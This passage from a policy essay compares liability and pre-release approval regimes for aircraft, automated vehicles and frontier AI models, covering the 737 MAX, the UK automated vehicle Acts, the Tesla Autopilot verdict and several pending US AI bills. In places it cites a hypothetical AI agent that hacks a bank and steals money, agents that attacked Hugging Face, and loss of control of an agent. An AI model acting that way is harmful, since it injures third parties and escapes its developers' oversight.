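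The study also doesn't show whether manufacturers design less safe planes when they face less liability. The 1994 act would be a weak test of that anyway, because it still allows suits during a plane's first 18 years, and a company designing a plane today cares much less about a lawsuit 18 years away than about one next year. At a discount rate of 7%, a $1 million judgment in 18 years costs the company about $300,000 in today's money.

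### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated approval

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a type certificate from 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. Like a cleared medical device, it relied partly on the approval of an older product, although the FAA also had to approve the changes.

Boeing's own staff did much of the safety checking for the 737 Max. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains that the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization program lets companies carry out safety checks that the agency would normally do. Delegation is a natural response to manufacturers knowing more about their products than the regulator does, but it gives the work to people whose employer wants the product approved. Under proposals to have private evaluators test AI models, the evaluators would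 face a similar conflict if developers chose and paid them.

The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and Boeing had removed references to it from pilots' materials. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft remained in service, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

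An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The office also found that the process did not ensure adequate independence for Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. It still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule for modified versions of existing aircraft.

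In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that two fatal crashes of a "compliant" airplane were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system. They accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it served the company it was supposed to oversee. Business Jet Traveler describes one of the committee's examples, in which a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not relay them to the agency, and Boeing made no adequate change to the design.

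Delegation was one problem, but prosecutors also alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. An agency that relied less on the company's staff could also have been misled, but it would have had a better chance of noticing the deception.

### What the lawsuits and the prosecution added

American law allowed the families to sue Boeing even though the FAA had certified the plane. The vast majority settled on undisclosed terms. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24, and in August another awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a UN engineer, according to BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026). Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had wanted a jury's verdict rather than money directly from Boeing. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*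 (Finn, 2026) reports that at the trial, more than seven years after the crash, she heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court for the first time.

The threat of paying such large sums did not prevent the crashes. If Boeing had paid $29 million for each of the 346 deaths, the total would have been about $10 billion. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crisis and the worldwide grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. So even at the rate a jury set, damages for the deaths would have cost Boeing less than losing permission to fly the plane. Investors are also suing, claiming that the company misrepresented the plane's safety, and in May 2026 an appeals court agreed to review whether they could sue as a group (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*, 2026).

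Boeing was solvent and needed approval, and no cap limited what it might owe the victims' families. Certification and liability both failed because the people making decisions either didn't appreciate the danger of MCAS or didn't tell those who needed to know.

Criminal law can at least punish a company for misleading the regulator. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, it decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. The two sides negotiated a guilty plea, which a judge rejected that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute under a new agreement with Boeing, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

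The Fifth Circuit let the result stand in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach meant the agreement no longer bound anyone. The same court had rejected their challenge as premature in 2023. Their lawyer understandably complained about this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), since the families never got a ruling on whether a court could set the agreement aside.

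The prosecution did bring the families more money. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a $444.5 million fund was about to start paying the estate of each person killed an equal share, nearly $1.3 million. An earlier agreement had provided a $500 million fund, bringing the total from the two agreements to $944.5 million.

They did less to restore confidence in certification. Two leaders of the House committee, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), had already complained that the FAA was reluctant even to consider civil enforcement against Boeing. ArcaMax reports that the trial judge, when he dismissed the criminal case, warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public but concluded that he couldn't refuse it merely because he disagreed with the government.

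## Automated vehicles: liability rules before authorisation

Different bodies created aviation's liability rules and its certification system. The British government planned both for automated vehicles, which can drive without anyone watching the road, and decided to start with liability. In January 2017 it said it would regulate "in waves of reform", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Parliament passed a liability statute in 2018 and an approval statute in 2024.

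### The insurer pays first

Most British motor claims depend on showing that a driver was careless. Such a claim would fail if software caused a crash while the person in the driving seat was lawfully reading a book, because she would have done nothing wrong. The victim would have to sue the manufacturer and prove that the software was defective.

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets the victim claim from the vehicle's insurer instead. The victim must show that the vehicle was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. It must also pay the person in the driving seat, unless the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. A policy can exclude her claim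 if she tampered with the software or skipped a safety-critical update. The insurer must still pay other victims, but can then try to recover the money from her.

Suppose an automated car turns across the path of a cyclist, who suffers £400,000 of losses but was a quarter to blame because he had no lights. The car's insurer owes him £300,000. If the manufacturer would have been liable to the cyclist, perhaps because of a software defect, the insurer can claim the £300,000 from the manufacturer. If nobody else was liable, the insurer bears the cost and presumably raises its premiums.

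The Act therefore makes compensation easier to get without making manufacturers liable for anything new. It could still make them more careful, because an insurer is better able to sue them than an injured person is. If one software fault injures twenty people, each of them may find it too expensive to hire an expert. An insurer that has paid each of them £300,000 has £6 million to recover and can use the same expert in every claim. In Shavell's model, this would raise the probability that the manufacturer pays for the harm it causes.

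### A list with no vehicles on it

All of this applies only to vehicles on an official list. The Act requires the transport secretary to list every vehicle that, in the secretary's opinion, can safely drive itself in at least some circumstances and may lawfully do so on British roads. This duty began in April 2021, according to the annotated text of the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. That month, ministers suggested that cars with automated lane keeping, a system for slow motorway traffic, might qualify.

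The government's web page for the list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), appeared in April 2022 with no vehicles on it, and the list was still empty in May 2026. By then, nearly eight years after Parliament created the insurer's duty to pay, the duty had not applied to any accident.

The liability rule in the 2018 Act depended on an official safety decision, although the Act looks like a pure liability statute. The Act didn't define "safely", provide a way to apply for listing, make any company responsible for keeping a listed vehicle safe, or set out what should happen if a listed vehicle turned out to be dangerous. Parliament had enacted liability first, but the rule could have no effect until somebody approved a vehicle.

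The Act did settle a question that worried insurers, years before they had to price the risk, and Parliament kept the rule in 2024. The empty list did little harm because hardly any vehicles could have been on it. A similar gap would matter much more for AI models because hundreds of millions of people already use them.

### What the second Act adds

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) creates the missing approval system. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and conditions, so a car might qualify for motorways but not for city streets. Ministers must assess safety using a published statement of principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

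Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, which partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, and can also suspend one while investigating a suspected breach.

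Some authorised vehicles will have a *user-in-charge*, a person in the driving seat who may need to take over. Others will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must deal with any problems during the journey. A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. If it runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company. The user-in-charge can lose this immunity by failing to take over in time when the vehicle tells them to. The immunity covers only criminal law, so anyone the car injures can still claim from the insurer under the 2018 Act.

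Parliament had to amend the 2018 Act to make it fit with the 2024 Act. The amendments abolished the list and defined an automated vehicle as one that ministers have authorised (UK Parliament, 2024). The 2024 Act also lets ministers require companies to share data with insurers. An insurer that wants to recover money from a manufacturer needs to know what the software did before the crash, and the 2018 Act gave it no special right to find out.

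Most of the new system has yet to start.

| Provision | Enacted | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official list of self-driving vehicles | 2018 | April 2021 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | 2024 | May 2026 |
| Restrictions on words such as "self-driving" in marketing | 2024 | January 2027 |
| Authorisation of vehicles | 2024 | Planned for 2027 |

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that ministers were consulting on the draft safety principles until September 2026. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Until authorisation begins, listing under the 2018 Act remains the available route, as the government explained in a consultation on the marketing rules.

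The passenger permits started earlier because the government wanted pilot services on the road before the full system was ready. The permits require the consent of local bodies, which may consider more than safety. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes congestion and accessibility among its criteria for consent. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the permit route was still unused by early September 2026. The developer Wayve was offering rides through Uber under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver.

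If a pilot service goes driverless before authorisation begins, the insurer's duty to pay will cover its cars only if ministers list them. Otherwise, an injured pedestrian will have to rely on the ordinary law that Parliament set out to improve in 2018.

### Germany already had a general rule

Germany could rely on its existing liability law for automated cars. Since 1909, that law has made the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, strictly liable for injuries and damage the vehicle causes in operation. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. Keepers must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer, whether a person or a computer was driving.

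In 2017 Germany allowed drivers to hand control to an automated system and turn their attention from the road, as long as they stayed ready to take it back. Cars with such systems have to record whether the driver or the system was in control and when the system prompted the driver to take over. The legislature also raised the cap on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries caused by these systems from €5 million to €10 million. In 2021 it allowed vehicles with no driver in approved areas. These need an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and a human supervisor who can shut them down remotely.

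In December 2021, the authority approved a Mercedes system for use in slow motorway traffic. If a car with that system had hit someone on its first day on the road, the victim could have claimed from the insurer without waiting for an official to add the car to a list.

Germany is therefore a better example than Britain of liability rules that worked before approval. But the German rule was more than a century old and applied to every car, so it doesn't show that a legislature should write new liability rules for a new technology before setting up approval. Until approval is in place, a liability rule is more useful if it depends on what happened to the victim rather than on the product's official status.

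The keeper is also usually not the company that wrote the software. As in Britain, the manufacturer pays only if it is liable under other rules, so holding the keeper strictly liable compensates victims but does less to make manufacturers careful than one might expect.

### American manufacturers certify themselves

Car makers in the United States don't need federal approval before selling a vehicle. Under a 1966 statute, the government sets safety standards and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles already on sale and order recalls. The standards cover things like brakes and seat belts, and none yet includes a general test of how well software drives.

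Under the statute's savings clause, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The clause has protected most lawsuits, but not all.

Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when her 1987 Honda hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belts, but she argued that the car's design was defective because it had no airbag. Federal rules had required only some 1987 cars to have airbags or other automatic protection, and manufacturers could choose which kind. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four. The Department of Transportation had wanted manufacturers to introduce a variety of devices gradually, and the majority thought a state-law duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan.

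The Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), unanimously letting Thanh Williamson's family sue after she died in a minivan seat that had a lap belt but no shoulder belt. Federal rules let manufacturers choose either design for that seat, mainly because the department had doubted that shoulder belts there were worth their cost. It did not particularly want manufacturers to use different designs.

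Under these decisions, the effect of a savings clause depends on why the regulator gave companies a choice. Regulators could avoid some of this litigation by stating, when they write a flexible standard, whether they want to protect companies from liability for the choices it allows.

### Uber in Arizona and Cruise in California

States decide whether companies may operate automated vehicles on their roads, and their rules differ widely. In December 2016 Uber started testing in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor had publicly welcomed the company.

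In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order changes, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was in control. It relied on a safety driver to intervene, but the driver was looking at her phone.

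The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the driver's inattention, but it also criticized Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no civil court decided whether the company had been careless. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had California's permission to run driverless taxis. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that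 its staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor connection but had not told them about the dragging.

These cases are weaker evidence for prior approval than they might seem. California's permits did not prevent the Cruise crash, and it is doubtful that its permit process would have revealed the flaws in Uber's software, because the state relied heavily on companies' own certifications of their vehicles. Arizona could also stop a company from testing, and its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death, although Uber had already paused them.

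California's permits were more useful after the crash than before it. Cruise had to keep the regulator's trust to stay in business, so hiding bad news was very risky. It stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of California suspending its permits, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion. Cruise reportedly settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. As with Boeing, losing permission to operate hurt the company far more than compensating the victim.

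Uber's move to Arizona suggests that if only one state requires approval, it may just shift the risk to wherever the company can test its product instead. An AI developer could move even more easily, though moving would not avoid a rule that covers any model available to the state's residents.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict about driving software concerns a Tesla that was not legally self-driving. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and struck a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and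 injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending that August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The victims' side waited more than six years for the verdict and, after seven, still had no final judgment.

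The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have included three features:

- a restriction on using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that none of the three features was standard in 2019. They also warn that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may brake for no reason and cause a crash behind it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

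The braking objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to the road restriction. The restriction didn't require hindsight either. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they weren't designed for. Tesla had this recommendation about 19 months before the Key Largo crash. If Autopilot had needed an agency's approval, the agency could have insisted on the change.

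The size of the award is easier to defend as deterrence than as punishment. Tesla owes $243 million, which is about 5.7 times its share of the harm but less than its average daily revenue in 2024. That is the right amount under Shavell's formula if companies in Tesla's position pay for only about 18% of the harm they are responsible for. But Florida law bases punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, so this argument may not help the plaintiffs on appeal.

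Regulation was slow too. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. The recall came more than four years after the crash, but 20 months before the verdict.

Neither British Act would have changed the victims' claims, because Autopilot needs a driver's attention, so it would not count as self-driving. The marketing rules are more relevant. Simmons & Simmons explain that from January 2027, companies may not describe such a car as "self-driving" or "autonomous". "Autopilot" isn't on the list of restricted words, but a broader offence covers marketing likely to make people think they can stop watching the road.

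### Federal bills in 2026

Congress has still not passed a statute on the safety of automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act would prohibit companies from selling an automated driving system unless they had prepared a *safety case*, a set of arguments and evidence that the system is safe. Under Bilirakis's (2026) *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, the government would see the safety case only if it asked for it. The manufacturer would judge for itself whether the system was safe, so this would be self-certification rather than government approval.

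The bill would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has a safety case. It would leave them in charge of traffic laws and insurance. It would also preserve common-law liability, but in almost the same words as the 1966 savings clause, which did not keep Geier's claim from being preempted. If the Department of Transportation later adopted a standard that deliberately gave manufacturers several options, a company could argue that federal law protected its choice. Congress could prevent this by stating that no standard under the act displaces a claim for damages.

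Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against that version, but she still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, has gone further. Its rules for automated vehicles mainly concern heavy trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that a manufacturer would have to certify, based on a safety case, that its truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. If the truck could drive without human help, the manufacturer would also normally take on the driver's legal duties while the truck was on the road. A person hit by a truck that ran a red light could then hold the manufacturer to the same duties as a human driver, which should be much easier than proving a software defect. The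 bill would leave strict liability and existing common-law defences in place.

Congress is considering a new liability rule and a new safety requirement in the same bill, but the safety requirement does not include official approval. The liability rule is arguably the stronger of the two, because a manufacturer could write an overconfident safety case and sell its trucks before any official had checked the case, but it would still be liable for how the trucks drove.

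The House transportation committee passed the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. After Democrats won the House that month, campaigners urged them to abandon the bill, partly for fear that it would speed the release of untested vehicles. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, replied that there wasn't time to start from scratch (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026).

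Meanwhile, states are writing their own rules for automated trucks (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). The federal government could also act without a new statute. In September the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Under the 1966 statute, manufacturers would certify their own compliance with those standards too.

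## Which has come first in AI law so far

Before legislating on automated vehicles, the British government decided whether liability rules or safety approval should come first. Governments have mostly not planned the order for frontier AI. They have tended to pass safety rules before new liability rules, but outside China those safety rules let a developer release a model without anyone's permission.

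### The European Union kept its safety statute and dropped a liability directive

The European Commission originally wanted both safety and liability rules. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Under the directive, claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a developer had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Many of those duties were in the AI Act, so the directive would have achieved much less without the Act.

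The AI Act became law in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. The company in the earlier example would probably have to examine whether its agent could break into a bank, but it could release the agent without approval. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, a year after they began. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to withdraw a model.

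Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. This is a form of grandfathering, but it has a firm end date, unlike the exemption Congress gave old medical devices.

The liability law that survived is the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and states that software is a product, a point that American courts haven't settled. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier models fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, unless a later update changes them substantially. Developers replace their leading models so often that this gap should close quickly. The delay could be longer in a country that is late in writing the directive into its national law, because claimants generally can't sue a private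 company under a directive alone.

A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a claimant. But compliance gives the developer a complete defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. The developer can usually also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a good deal for AI models, because their behaviour still surprises their developers.

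The bank would get nothing under this directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not stolen money.

The EU enacted its safety rules before its liability rules, the safety rules also took effect first, and neither set overrides the other. But the AI Act doesn't require approval for general-purpose models, so the EU isn't an example of putting approval first.

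### China requires acceptance before public release

China comes closest to putting approval first. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services were issued in July 2023 and took effect that August. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their public service could influence public opinion, a condition that covers nearly any popular chatbot. In practice, filing works much like approval, because officials test the service and the company waits for them to accept the filing before launching it.

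A 2024 technical standard shows roughly what officials look for in these assessments. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer. Many of the listed risks concern political or otherwise prohibited content, so a model could do very well on these tests and still be good at hacking into banks' computer systems.

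The measures also exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a rule like this would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

China left compensation to its general law. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, makes people liable for harm they cause through fault and makes producers liable for defective products. The Hangzhou Internet Court has treated a chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user has to prove fault. China therefore enacted its approval rules and brought them into force before any new liability rule, but a provider whose filing has been accepted can still be sued.

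### American states chose disclosure

California's legislature tried to make developers pay for harm. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The bill would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages as well as penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which drops the general duty of care. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions of dollars on its models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will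 affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so the bill did not require safety approval either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to changes that would bring it much closer to California's law and remove the prohibition. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

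The California and New York laws give victims no new right to compensation, but they could make existing rights more useful. If a company promised in its published framework to test agents for hacking ability, but released this agent without doing so, the bank's lawyers have something specific to show a jury. Galasso and Luo found that public reports of device problems affected the likelihood of lawsuits, which suggests that this could matter in practice.

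California also made a small change to liability. Two weeks after signing SB 53, the state's disclosure law, Newsom signed AB 316, which prevents defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. AB 316 creates no new duty. Both laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Rhode Island legislators have proposed a much stronger change in SB 358, which would make developers strictly liable for some harms.

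| Law | Enacted | In force | Effect on suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's Interim Measures | July 2023 | August 2023 | Leave general liability law in place |
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | June 2024 | August 2025 | A breach may help prove a defect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | October 2024 | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Strict liability for defective software |
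| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | No new claim for victims |
| California AB 316 | October 2025 | January 2026 | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | No new claim for victims |

### Does the federal government already approve models?

Congress has not required approval for AI models, but some observers think an informal approval system exists. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a new licensing bill would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

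The government examines some models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after they came out. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the White House issued an executive order on AI security shortly before two members of Congress released a draft bill in June 2026. The order provided for federal reviews of frontier models, but these were voluntary.

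The White House has since become more demanding. In October it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By December the group had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

A voluntary review is an evaluation rather than a licensing requirement, however seriously companies take it. But a developer that sells to the government, or worries about what officials might do next, may well hold back a model those officials dislike. If every developer does this, the result looks a lot like licensing.

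Federal approval has come first at most in practice, not in law, and the difference would matter if a company disagreed with the officials. Under a licensing statute, releasing the model anyway would be illegal, and the company could normally ask a court to review the refusal. An informal objection leaves both sides unsure of their legal position, and a new president could abandon informal review without asking Congress. Informal review also helps the bank less, because it need not produce a published standard that a court could compare with what the company did.

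### How Congress moved away from preemption

The June 2026 draft was the Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Trahan stressing that it could change in response to feedback. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that it would have displaced state rules on how developers train, evaluate and release frontier models, but left state product liability law in place. For three years, no state could have introduced its own approval requirement, but victims could still have sued, which is the reverse of what happened with fully approved medical devices.

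In July the two sponsors produced the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the act would have barred states from imposing new requirements that developers be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, but it preserved "generally applicable laws".

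Negligence law is generally applicable, so most lawsuits would probably have survived. But if a jury had found the company careless for not hiring an outside tester, the company could have used the same reasoning as Medtronic in Riegel to argue that the verdict imposed a new auditing obligation.

Many Democrats disliked the preemption clause, and Trahan revised the bill in November. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main frontier AI bills now before Congress would preempt stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift.

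### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

The other two bills are very new. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but these regulators would have quite different jobs.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
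| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the checking | Licensed outside verifiers | Outside verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Is approval required before release? | No | Yes | The government can veto a release |

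MONITOR is the clearest example of an approval bill. If it became law without a clause on lawsuits, an approval would only be evidence that the developer took care, so the bank could still sue.

FRONTIER is mainly a disclosure and audit law with an emergency brake. Its duties increase with a developer's size. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would need a verifier to continuously assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. The benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA weighs high-risk medical devices in a similar way, but under FRONTIER a private organization would make the judgment, and an unfavourable one would not by itself stop a release.

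If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

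The definition of catastrophe is narrow, requiring at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An agent that might steal $2 million from a bank would fall far below this threshold, although losing control of the agent would still be a reportable incident.

In the July version, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. So FRONTIER might have weakened the government's current influence over releases, while MONITOR would turn that influence into law.

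FRONTIER doesn't help victims sue, and federal and participating state attorneys general would collect its penalties. But the July text, in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, also required a separate annual audit of each large developer. The audit report would have to describe any material departure from the company's own safety framework. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and plaintiffs' lawyers would read it closely.

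The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change both safety regulation and liability. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The attack on the bank fits that description almost exactly, but the bank could recover only if the act covered purely financial losses.

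The proposal's sponsors have left room for states to go further. Sara Jacobs calls it a floor rather than a ceiling in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, also wants Utah and other states to be able to write their own safeguards.

### When the protections would start

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its protections would begin in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. If, as in the earlier invented example, there were four releases a year, each with a 1% risk of disaster, those 18 months would include six releases and about a 6% chance of disaster.

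The first outside assessment under FRONTIER could take even longer. Under the July text, Commerce would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and would then have to license one that can take on a client. The largest developers would have a year from then to hire a verifier, which would have to report at least every six months. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first report would arrive two years after enactment, plus however long the licensing took. Incident reporting could start much sooner, because Commerce would have to set up a system for it within 180 days.

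Some delay is hard to avoid when a statute depends on evaluators nobody has hired yet. A liability rule can take effect immediately because the courts already exist. Congress could therefore enact both halves of SAFE on the same day and still put liability into force first.

### Proposals that begin with lawsuits

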